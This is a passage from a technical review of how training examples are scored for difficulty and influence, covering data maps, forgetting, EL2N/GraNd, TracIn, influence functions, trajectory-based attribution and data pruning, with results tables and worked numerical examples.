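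Ethayarajh and colleagues compute PVI mainly on examples the model has not trained on, so memorisation does not hide how difficult they are. On SNLI, PVI closely tracked confidence. They leave open-ended text generation to future work, since a generative model has no short list of labels whose probabilities can be compared.

### Training on the ambiguous third

To find out what each region of a data map contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained text model, on a full dataset. They then retrained it on a third of the data, all taken from one region.

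The experiments used four datasets. The task in WinoGrande is to choose which of two options fills a gap in a sentence. In SNLI and MultiNLI, it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on test examples from the same dataset, then accuracy on out-of-distribution examples, which come from a separate source.

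| Dataset | All data | Random third | Hard-to-learn third | Ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 79.7 / 86.0 | 73.3 / 85.6 | 77.9 / 87.2 | 78.7 / 87.6 |
| SNLI | 92.0 / 61.8 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 92.2 / 63.5 |
| MultiNLI | 90.2 / 65.0 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 90.1 / 66.9 |
| QNLI | 93.7 / 81.7 | 92.7 / 78.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

Training on the ambiguous third beat training on a random third in every comparison. It also beat training on the full dataset by 1.6 to 2.2 points on the out-of-distribution tests, and its accuracy on the original datasets was within about a point of full-dataset training.

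Some of these gains rest on few examples. WinoGrande's out-of-distribution test has 424 questions, so a gain of 1.6 points is about seven questions. SNLI and MultiNLI share a test of 1,105 sentence pairs, and their figures are the best of three runs, not the average. The QNLI result is firmer, with a gain of about 117 questions out of 5,324. The scores improve on all four datasets, which is more persuasive than any single gain.

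On WinoGrande, training on the third of examples with the highest confidence gave worse results than training on a random third, on both the original test (69.4) and the out-of-distribution one (83.9). Selection by forgetting beat random selection on the original test (75.5) but not on the out-of-distribution one (84.8). This may be because the model trained for only six epochs, which allows at most three forgetting events per example if each example is checked once per epoch. Fine-tuning runs are usually short, so the forgetting score is likely to be coarse for pretrained text models in general.

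When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it performed at chance, although it could learn from a random 17%. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones made training work again. The model then beat the random selection on the original test, but these mixtures did no better than random on the out-of-distribution test. High-variability examples therefore help when combined with others, but training on a small selection of them alone can fail completely.

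### A score from an untrained network

If a score measures a property of the example rather than of the training run, an engineer can compute it once and reuse it for any later model. Otherwise, a new run may need a new ranking. The first published version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* supported the first possibility, reporting that GraNd could pick out a better-than-random training set at initialisation, before any training.

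Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not reproduce this, and a simple case suggests why. In a linear classifier without a bias term, the length of the loss gradient is

‖*p* − *y*‖ × ‖*x*‖,

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values. An untrained classifier with ten classes gives each a probability of roughly 0.1, so ‖*p* − *y*‖ is about 0.95 for every picture, whatever its label. Only ‖*x*‖ still varies, and a picture with pixel values twice as large gets twice the score.

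Kirsch found a strong correlation between GraNd at initialisation and ‖*x*‖ in three implementations of CIFAR-10 training. Neither quantity beat random pruning.

The original result came from a software bug. When the researchers requested the checkpoint at step 0, the loading function acted as if no step had been given and loaded the latest checkpoint, so the scores reported for untrained networks came from trained ones. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper and withdrawn the claim. Their results for EL2N at epoch 20 did reproduce, and GraNd also worked at that stage.

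Kirsch's formula for EL2N squares the length of the error, while Paul and colleagues' formula does not. Squaring can't change how examples rank in a single run, but it can change their ranking when scores are averaged over several runs. Suppose one example has error lengths of 0.1 and 1.1 in two runs, and another has 0.7 in both. The first has the lower average without squaring (0.60 versus 0.70) but the higher average with squaring (0.61 versus 0.49).

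### Agreement between runs

Once the network has trained, its scores are fairly similar from one random seed to another.

| Score | Data | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Images | Single runs | 0.89 |
| Forgetting | Images | Totals over two sets of five runs | 0.98 |
| Confidence and variability | WinoGrande | Single runs | 0.75 or higher |
| PVI | SNLI | Single runs | 0.88 to 0.90 |

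Toneva and colleagues also checked how much forgetting happens by chance. They shuffled the gradients from a real run to make random updates of similar size, and these caused at most two forgetting events per example.

High correlations between runs are compatible with Kwok and colleagues' finding that every score they tested ranked most images inconsistently. If scores from two runs followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.89, about 15% of examples would fall in the easy half in one run and the hard half in the other. At 0.98, the share would be around 7%, within the 5% to 20% that Kwok and colleagues measured with five-run averages. These figures are rough because forgetting counts are not normally distributed.

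Kwok and colleagues found that scores generally varied more between runs for hard examples than for easy ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to inspect the hardest few.

A second score from the same run is a poor check on the first, because the same random variation affects both and accounts for part of their agreement. Within a single run, GraNd and EL2N agreed more closely than one would expect from their averages over many runs. The same was true of forgetting and the time at which the network permanently learned an example.

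Averaging scores over runs is the obvious remedy for this noise. Paul and colleagues averaged over ten runs, which they called essential for pruning with GraNd and EL2N, and reported little benefit beyond 10 to 20. Anand and colleagues avoided scores that need many runs. Their test on text is more realistic as a result, but noise could account for some of a score's failures.

### Agreement between architectures

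Paul and colleagues used EL2N scores from a ResNet-18 to choose CIFAR-10 training images for a VGG13, an image network of a different design. The VGG13 became as accurate as it did with images chosen by its own scores. They concluded that the ranking is a property of the dataset. Toneva and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 to choose images for a larger network, which took four times as long to train. The larger network kept nearly all its accuracy when trained without the 30% of images that the ResNet-18 forgot least.

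These experiments test whole subsets, and two rankings can give equally good subsets while disagreeing about many individual images. Kwok and colleagues looked at individual images and found that changing the architecture changed the difficulty of many by more than random variation could explain. For most scoring methods, the difficulty of eight well-chosen images was enough to tell without error whether the scores came from a ResNet or a VGG. The images that best distinguished the two architectures were visibly harder than those whose difficulty stayed constant.

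*Trivial or impossible* (2021) reports that nearly 60% of the ImageNet images it examined were classified correctly by either every model or none. This helps to explain why the overall agreement is nevertheless high. Agreement about these images can hide considerable disagreement about the rest.

How well PVI scores agree across models also depends on the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that scores from different pretrained text models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. They attribute the lower correlations to CoLA's texts containing less information that the models can use, which makes the estimates noisier.

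The scores seem to partly reflect properties of the examples themselves. On SNLI, the model's confidence was low on examples where human annotators disagreed about the label. But Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the same example could fall in different regions of the data map when they replaced RoBERTa with BERT, an earlier and weaker model. The broad order of difficulty is mostly the same across models, but a particular hard example may rank differently.

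### From small models to large ones

For large language models, it is useful to know whether a small model can rank the data. *FTFT* (2023) found that, with a few exceptions, a small pretrained text classifier's data map could select data for a larger one. The small models that worked tended to place more of the data in the easy region, so a model whose map shows nearly all examples as difficult is probably too weak to use.

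*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studied generative models as they learned which of two answers people preferred. Across ten runs, models of 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test examples in a consistent order. This is encouraging, but the largest model was less than five times the size of the smallest.

Most of the evidence on wider gaps in model size is about quantities related to these scores. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models on ten different training sets and compared how the choice of set affected their losses. The effects were generally similar for models with 57 million parameters and models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much compute. On two tasks, the losses of small models that did no better than guessing still predicted the large models' losses well. The match was weaker on two question-answering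 tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models. The study compared whole training sets, so it does not show that small and large models would rank individual training examples alike.

The settings of the small run matter as well as its size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used small models to rank data recipes, meaning different ways of assembling a training set. The correlation between their rankings and those of large models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at much smaller ones.

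*RELIC* (2025) asks more recent models whether a string of symbols follows a given set of grammatical rules. Most of the models agreed on which strings were hard, but the smallest again stood out, with GPT-4.1 nano and mini tending to disagree with the others.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models instead of one. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers how hard each question is from which test-takers get it right. This removes the quirks of any one training run, but the result describes difficulty for a population of models, which may differ from difficulty for a particular model.

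Generative models add a source of noise that classifiers lack, because the same checkpoint can give different answers to the same question. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined difficulty labels in reinforcement learning, which researchers assign by sampling several answers to each problem. With 32 answers per problem, the sets of problems given a particular label in two separately trained models had an overlap of 0.751, where 1 would mean identical sets. Measuring a single model twice gave an overlap of only 0.798, so sampling too few answers could account for about four fifths of the apparent disagreement between training runs.

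## Gradient products: TracIn, influence functions and self-influence

TracIn and influence functions score pairs of examples, unlike the difficulty scores described so far. They estimate how training on one example affects the loss on the other by multiplying the gradients of the two examples' losses with respect to the parameters.

### From one training step to TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step on one example, *z*. Write *g*(*z*) for the gradient of the loss on *z* and η for the learning rate. The step changes the parameters by −η*g*(*z*). If the step is small, the loss on another example, *z*′, changes by roughly the dot product of that movement with *g*(*z*′):

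change in loss on *z*′ ≈ −η × *g*(*z*) · *g*(*z*′).

A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The dot product of two gradients is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, in which case a step that lowers the loss on *z* also lowers the loss on *z*′.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradients are (3, 4) for *z* and (1, −1) for *z*′, and the learning rate is 0.1. The dot product is 3 − 4 = −1, so a gradient step on *z* raises the loss on *z*′ by about 0.1. The step lowers both parameters, which reduces the loss on *z*. For *z*′, lowering the first parameter reduces the loss by about 0.3, but lowering the second raises it by about 0.4.

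TracIn adds up these effects over training:

TracIn(*z*, *z*′) = the sum, over the steps that used *z*, of η × *g*(*z*) · *g*(*z*′).

Garima and colleagues call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. If a step uses a batch of *b* examples, each gets 1/*b* of its own dot product. In an idealised version that uses one example per step and the actual change in loss, all the training examples' scores add up to exactly the total fall in the loss on *z*′.

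The gradient estimate is accurate for small steps. On a handwritten-digit classification network, Garima and colleagues compared the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test digits and found a correlation of 0.978.

That test checks the accounting of one training run, which can be correct and still differ from counterfactual influence. If *z* had been absent, later steps on similar examples might have lowered the loss on *z*′ anyway. As Hammoudeh and Lowd put it, TracIn treats the training set as fixed and follows the model's change over time. With a neural network, TracIn would normally assign influence to both of the identical cat photographs, although removing either one alone may change nothing. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage over leave-one-out influence. It does help with finding relevant data, but it causes errors in predicting the effect of a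 deletion.

### Choosing checkpoints

Replaying every training step is impractical, so the usual form of TracIn uses saved checkpoints:

TracIn(*z*, *z*′) ≈ the sum over checkpoints of η × *g*(*z*) · *g*(*z*′),

with both gradients computed at the checkpoint. This treats *z* as if the model had trained on it once at each checkpoint. An engineer can therefore compute the score for an example that was never in the training data, just as one can compute VoG for a test image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

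For TracIn, Garima and colleagues advise choosing checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily and avoiding the unstable start of training. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the last three checkpoints for VoG, but these are not the best ones for TracIn, because most loss gradients are tiny by the end of training and contribute little to a sum of products. On the digit network, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did.

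The choice of checkpoint also affects which examples rank highest. In a test with deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, the top tenth of the ranking contained more mislabelled deer and frogs at checkpoint 30 and more mislabelled trucks at checkpoint 150. Garima and colleagues attribute this to the network learning different classes at different times.

### Self-influence is squared gradient size

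When *z* and *z*′ are the same example, the dot product is the squared length of its gradient, so TracIn's version of self-influence is

self-influence(*z*) = the sum over checkpoints of η × ‖*g*(*z*)‖².

For the gradient (3, 4), this is 0.1 × (9 + 16) = 2.5. The result is never negative and contains no information about any other example, so it can't show whether *z* helps or harms the model on new data.

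At a single checkpoint, TracIn self-influence is the learning rate times the square of GraNd for one run, so the two scores rank examples identically and self-influence is a difficulty score. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) found high average self-influence both for text with jumbled words and for text from a mismatched domain. Like other difficulty scores, a high self-influence score is therefore ambiguous, because it can indicate damaged text or text that may be perfectly good.

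*Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (2020) interprets high self-influence as a sign that a model can memorise an example but would struggle to learn its content from other examples. This interpretation suits self-influence measured by retraining but is less secure for the gradient version, which is closely related to EL2N and may match retraining-based memorisation values no better than EL2N did.

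A gradient's length can also depend on things other than the example. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise, and the length of their gradients depends partly on the timestep, which sets how much noise the training image contains. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) tested two influence methods, one of them biased by the timestep, on a mixture of 200 handwritten zeros and 5,000 pictures of planes. Both methods gave the zeros high self-influence, so finding obvious outliers is a weak test that a biased score can pass. Among the planes, the highest scores went to pictures with strong contrast and unusual backgrounds, much like the cluttered pictures at the top of VoG rankings.

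Gradient size also affects scores for training-test pairs. Misclassified training examples have large gradients, so they appear as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated test examples. Garima and colleagues removed these misclassified examples from their lists of influential examples to make the remaining pattern clearer.

### What the inverse Hessian adds

Influence functions aim to estimate how a model's predictions would change if a training example were removed. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from statistics to machine learning.

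At the minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of all *n* examples cancel out. Removing *z* upsets the balance by *g*(*z*)/*n*, and the parameters move until the gradients of the remaining examples cancel again. The size of that movement depends on the Hessian, *H*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the average gradient by *H*Δ, so balance returns when *H*Δ = *g*(*z*)/*n*. Solving for Δ and taking its dot product with *g*(*z*′) gives

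influence of *z* on *z*′ ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(*z*′) · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*).

A positive value means that removing *z* would raise the loss on *z*′, as with leave-one-out influence.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. If the loss in the two-parameter model has a curvature of 1 along the first parameter and 10 along the second, the other examples resist changes to the second parameter more strongly, and *H*⁻¹ shrinks the gradient of *z* from (3, 4) to (3, 0.4). Its dot product with (1, −1) is then 2.6 instead of −1, so *z* helps *z*′ once the score accounts for curvature.

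Self-influence also no longer depends only on gradient size. The gradients (5, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 5) all have a squared length of 25, but weighting them by the inverse of a diagonal Hessian with entries 1 and 10 gives scores of 25, 10.6 and 2.5. Among gradients of equal size, the score is highest when the gradient is concentrated on the parameters that other examples constrain least.

Koh and Liang showed a similar effect with a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7 when the Hessian was left out. Including the Hessian showed that many training 7s were harmful.

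They also used influence functions to trace a model's error to training data they had altered. They removed 20 children from a dataset of diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. They then trained a linear model to predict whether patients would return, and it misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patients, although the model's weight for being a child did not stand out.

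### The assumptions that deep networks break

The derivation requires a loss with a single minimum and a model that has reached it. Linear classifiers with suitable regularization meet both conditions, and Koh and Liang's predictions for them closely matched the results of retraining. Deep networks have many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the Hessian may then have directions with zero or negative curvature, which leaves the classical formula undefined.

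Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses. They also add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so that inverting the matrix never requires dividing by zero.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the remaining disagreement with retraining into five parts:

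- Retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum, while the formula describes a small move from the existing one.
- Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters.
- If training stopped early, retraining can change the model simply by fitting the other data better.
- The formula treats the effect of removing an example as a straight line.
- Software only approximates the product with the inverse matrix.

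The first three caused most of the disagreement on every task, including one with a small language model. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions accurately approximate a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes what happens if one starts from the trained model and raises the loss on *z* while penalising changes to the parameters and to the predictions on the training data.

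The tests used networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss for each definition of removing an example.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
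| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time. With only 20 points, chance can easily produce correlations of 0.4 in either direction, so the first two columns show little except that there is no strong relationship. The agreement with the PBRF is much clearer, though the rank correlation is lower for some networks (0.52 for LeNet).

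Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 on a small deep network, which seems to conflict with these results. But they retrained from the existing parameters, and they tested the 100 most influential examples, whose effects should be easier to detect than those of random examples.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is still useful for many practical tasks, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples. It less accurately predicts how a model would change if it were retrained without some of the data, because it rules out the larger changes that retraining allows.

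### Three ways to reduce the computation

**Gradient similarity** leaves out the Hessian and compares two gradients directly, often only at the final checkpoint. Some versions divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them (−0.14 for *z* and *z*′). This stops examples with large gradients from dominating every list, but every example then has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the cosine cannot rank examples by self-influence. Heavy damping has much the same effect as leaving out the Hessian, because a large λ makes the curvature nearly equal in all directions. Damping is introduced to make the matrix invertible, but it can also change whether an example appears helpful or harmful. In the two-parameter model, *z* helps *z*′ when λ is below 26 and harms it above 26.

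**TrackStar** makes curvature-corrected comparison feasible for a language model's pretraining data. In an 8-billion-parameter model, each example's gradient contains 8 billion numbers, so storing the gradients of 365 million examples would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ numbers. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) projects each gradient onto a much shorter vector and stores it in an index. One pass over the data is then enough to compute an approximate Hessian. To explain an output, the method compares the output's gradient with every vector in the index, without first narrowing the search by matching words. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the size of the model and of the dataset. The paper applies it to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a collection of 160 billion tokens.

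**K-FAC and EK-FAC** approximate the curvature matrix by ignoring interactions between layers and splitting each layer's part into two small factors. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has 10¹² entries, while the two factors have 10⁶ each. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and re-estimates the curvature along each one. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that this improves influence estimates, though EK-FAC still assumes that layers are uncorrelated. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) derives an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on the curvature values, but the derivation assumes the true matrix has the same directions as the approximation, so the bound leaves out any error in the directions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization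 with Influence Functions* (2023) uses a damped Gauss-Newton matrix for language models.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong and Mlodozeniec, 2025) found that more accurate Hessian approximations consistently produced better influence scores in a controlled classification task. This was not guaranteed, because deep networks break the assumptions behind the influence-function formula. Most of the error came from K-FAC's inaccurate curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects.

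### Following an example through the rest of training

Influence functions use the model at the end of training, while TracIn adds up the effects of separate training steps without following how later steps change them. Other methods trace the effect of one step through all the steps after it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate these methods are and where their errors come from.

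Their retraining target is narrower than leave-one-out influence. They removed one example from one training update, kept every other batch and the batch order the same, and trained to the end. If training passes through the data three times, the example is still used in the other two passes. The true influence is the final loss on a validation example after this removal, minus its final loss in the original run. Because everything else stays the same, the comparison is nearly free of the random variation that affects ordinary retraining.

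Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the learning rate η times the batch gradient from the parameters. Ignoring the division by batch size, leaving out *z* at one step shifts the parameters by η*g*(*z*). Each later step multiplies this shift in each direction by approximately (1 − η × curvature in that direction). In the two-parameter model, the initial shift is (0.3, 0.4), and the next step multiplies the first number by 0.9 and the second by 0, leaving (0.27, 0). Right after the omission, the loss on *z*′ is about 0.1 lower than in the original run. One step later it is 0.27 higher, assuming the gradient of *z*′ has not changed, so a method that measures only the immediate effect can get the sign wrong.

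### Formulas for the wrong optimizer

Most methods of this kind assume SGD, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Omitting an example therefore changes later updates through these averages as well as through the parameters. The division also rescales each parameter's update separately, which can change the direction of a step.

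Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW that tracks the parameters and both running averages. It needs about three times the working memory and compute of the SGD formula. They trained four models with AdamW at three learning rates each and calculated the rank correlation between estimated and true influence. Each cell gives the learning rate, then the correlation for the SGD formula and for the AdamW formula.

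| Model | Highest learning rate | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 10⁻³: 0.08, 0.21 | 10⁻⁴: 0.24, 0.29 | 10⁻⁵: 0.72, 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³: 0.02, 0.09 | 10⁻⁴: 0.12, 0.51 | 10⁻⁵: 0.53, 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴: 0.37, 0.73 | 5 × 10⁻⁵: 0.43, 0.83 | 10⁻⁵: 0.48, 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶: 0.16, 0.28 | 2 × 10⁻⁶: 0.20, 0.34 | 5 × 10⁻⁷: 0.33, 0.67 |

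The AdamW formula was better in every case. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit networks with SGD instead, the SGD formula was better by a similarly wide margin. For the multilayer perceptron at a learning rate of 10⁻³, its correlation was 0.71, against 0.05 for the AdamW formula. The formula therefore needs to match the optimizer.

An estimate can remain poor despite a large relative gain. The biggest improvement in the table, 500%, raises the correlation for the convolutional network from 0.015 to only 0.09. At the highest learning rate for Llama, the corrected scores ranked examples only loosely in the right order. For both language models, the researchers saved memory by computing influence on random subsets of parameters, which may have lowered the correlations.

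### Why the error grows

Even with the right optimizer, the formula assumes the model responds linearly to a small shift in its parameters. Deng and colleagues show that the error this adds at each step is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square of the shift. The shift itself starts out proportional to the learning rate, so if it stays near its initial size, doubling the learning rate doubles the effect being estimated but multiplies the error added at each step by about eight.

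These errors accumulate until training ends, so the estimates are worst for examples used early in a long run. On the digit networks, the rankings of examples within a batch by estimated and true influence were almost identical near the end of training, at all three learning rates. The rankings agreed less for earlier batches.

The GPT-2 experiments show that this can matter within 100 training steps. The correlation of 0.73 came from three passes over 512 text blocks of 128 tokens, or 48 steps at a batch size of 32. With blocks of 256 tokens, it fell to 0.67. With twice as many of these longer blocks, and so 96 steps, it fell to 0.33, and the SGD formula's correlation fell to 0.16. A much smaller learning rate of 10⁻⁵ kept the AdamW correlation at 0.79 on the larger dataset. Real pretraining runs take many thousands of steps, so a method that works on a short fine-tuning run may fail on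 pretraining data.

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to predict the size of the error for each example without retraining. On the digit networks, the predicted and true errors had a rank correlation between 0.83 and 0.89. An engineer could use these predictions to discard the least reliable scores, though Deng and colleagues did not validate the method on a language model.

The same trade-off affects how many training steps ahead to look when using influence to choose each batch. A longer horizon captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. In one experiment on digits, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴.

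### Does an example have one influence?

Deng and colleagues use a target specific to one training run, and the same example may have a different effect in another. Critics of influence functions cite their poor match with leave-one-out retraining as evidence that they are unreliable. If an example's true effect changes from run to run, it is unclear what a single influence score would estimate.

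In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) reply that leave-one-out influence is noisy but still valid, because training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible models. They define an example's influence as the change in this distribution when the example is removed.

As an invented example, suppose the average effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation of 0.01, while the loss varies between runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.1. If researchers retrain once for each example, even a method that predicted every average effect perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.10 with their results. Averaging about 430 runs per example would raise the correlation to 0.9. A low correlation with a single retraining run is therefore only weak evidence against a method.

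Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found a new justification for influence functions that does not need a single minimum. They prove that, under certain conditions, tracing an example's effect through training gives the influence-function formula in the long run, plus a part along directions in which the loss is flat. To see why in the two-parameter model, suppose *z* contributes equally to every step, at a learning rate of 0.1. Its effects on the first parameter shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step and add up to 3 × 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3. Its effect on the second parameter lasts for only one step, which gives 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The total, (3, 0.4), equals *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*).

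On a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions correlated at about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions had little effect. The proof requires that the learning rate decay in a particular way and that training converge to a minimum. A language model trained on most of its data only once may be far from meeting these conditions.

Treating influence as a distribution also makes it possible to detect effects that don't show up in the average. In a one-dimensional regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example changed the average prediction most, while removing a different one changed the whole distribution most. Removing the second example moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also used influence functions to find handwritten digits whose removal would change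 the variance of a network's output but hardly move its average, and retraining confirmed these effects. The linear datamodeling score ranks effects by their average, so an attribution method could get a perfect score and still miss such examples.

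## Whether difficult examples are the useful ones

When researchers prune a dataset with a difficulty score, they usually keep the examples that rank as hardest. They reason that a model would get the easy examples right even without training on them, while the hard ones lie close to the decision boundary between classes, so removing the easy ones should reduce accuracy the least. Experiments on images support this when researchers remove a moderate share of the data, but when they remove most of it, keeping the hardest examples is much worse than keeping random ones.

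### The boundary argument

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by weight alone, with a cutoff halfway between the heaviest cat, at 6 kg, and the lightest dog, at 8 kg. The cutoff is 7 kg, and removing all the other animals from the data would not change it. If the next heaviest cat weighs 5 kg, removing the 6 kg cat would lower the cutoff to 6.5 kg. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, apply the same idea to many measurements at once. The few examples that determine the boundary are called support vectors.

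Toneva and colleagues suggest that images a network often forgets are the equivalent of support vectors. Their evidence is based on the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The more often the network forgot an image, the more negative the image's average margin was when it was forgotten (a rank correlation of −0.74). But an image with a very negative margin is far on the wrong side of the boundary. The most forgotten images may therefore be less like the borderline 6 kg cat than like a 12 kg cat or a dog mislabelled "cat".

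Evidence that easy images are redundant is more direct. Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained a network on the two groups in turn. Training on the forgettable images hardly reduced accuracy on the never-forgotten ones, while training on the never-forgotten images reduced accuracy on the forgettable ones much more.

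Even if hard examples shape the decision boundary, they may make the model less robust. In a two-dimensional example in *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), training on the full dataset made the boundary curve more around the hard points than training on easy points alone. This curvature left the easy points more vulnerable to small, deliberate changes.

### Removing the easy images

Toneva and colleagues then removed images in order, starting with the least forgotten, and retrained from scratch.

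| Dataset | Never forgotten | Removable with little or no loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92% | 80% |
| MNIST with scrambled pixels | 75% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 30% |

Removing 35% of the images from CIFAR-10 raised the test error from 3.99% by less than 0.2 percentage points. But on both versions of MNIST, the network still needed some of the images it had never forgotten. An image can be easy because the training set contains similar images, and some of those must be kept.

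Paul and colleagues used EL2N to remove half of CIFAR-10, and test accuracy improved slightly. On CIFAR-100, removing a quarter of the images lowered accuracy by at most about 1 point.

Both studies also found that the very hardest images are not the most useful. Toneva and colleagues removed 5,000 images at a time and found that removing more forgettable images did more damage, except for the most forgotten, some of which seemed to be doing harm. Paul and colleagues trained on 40% of CIFAR-10, moving the selection gradually from the easiest images towards the hardest. Accuracy rose until the selection included the hardest 500 or so images, about 1% of the dataset.

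The scores beat a random baseline, but only slightly. *Data Pruning* (Freese and Theunissen, 2026) repeated the experiment with forgetting and EL2N, and could remove about 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set with negligible loss of accuracy, where the scores beat random selection by only about 2 points. On MNIST it could remove about 90%, with an even smaller advantage over random selection. A gain of 2 points can still matter when errors are rare, since going from 93% to 95% accuracy removes more than a quarter of the errors.

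### Plentiful data and scarce data

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) develops a theory of when hard examples help. It uses perceptrons, linear classifiers that predict one class if the weighted sum of an example's features is positive and the other if it is negative. A "teacher" perceptron labels random examples, and a "student" perceptron learns from them. An example is hard if it lies close to the teacher's decision boundary. The student's error rate is the angle between its weight vector and the teacher's, divided by 180°.

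When data are plentiful, the student soon gets close to the teacher. Once the angle between them is 5°, the student classifies 97% of new inputs correctly, and only the 3% that fall between their boundaries reveal its mistakes. Such inputs become rarer as the student improves, so the error falls only in inverse proportion to the amount of data. Keeping only inputs near the boundary avoids much of this waste.

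When data are scarce, the student doesn't yet have even a rough estimate of the boundary, and hard inputs contain little information about where it is. Suppose there are 100 examples of 200 numbers each, and the student is trained on 50 of them. It adds up the inputs, reversing the sign of those with a negative label, and uses the total as its weights. Its expected error is about 45% with the hardest 50, 38% with a random 50 and 32% with the easiest 50. This student is cruder than the one in the theory and would do best with easy examples however much data it had, but it shows why hard examples are a poor choice when data are scarce.

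Sorscher and colleagues found the predicted switch when they used EL2N scores to choose which CIFAR-10 images to train a ResNet-18 on. Keeping hard images was better when they started with a large dataset, and keeping easy ones was better when they started with a small one. They suggest that earlier studies missed this because they started with large datasets.

The theory also predicts a limit to what pruning can gain. If an engineer always keeps the same share of the data, the error eventually goes back to falling in inverse proportion to the number of examples kept. The error can fall exponentially only if the engineer removes a larger share as the dataset grows. Pruning this way saves training compute, but someone still has to collect the larger dataset and, for most scores, label it.

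A good ranking is essential too. If the model that ranks the examples is 10° away from the teacher, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20°, the limit is 46%. Those angles correspond to error rates of only 6% and 11%, so even a fairly accurate model can rank examples too poorly for heavy pruning.

Sorscher and colleagues compared eight existing scores and two new ones on ImageNet. Most beat random selection, but only a few matched the accuracy of the full dataset with noticeably fewer images, and those still needed about 80% of the images. The best existing score was Feldman and Zhang's memorisation value, which takes a lot of computation. One of the new scores came close to it without using labels. It groups the images by their features in a pretrained network and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard.

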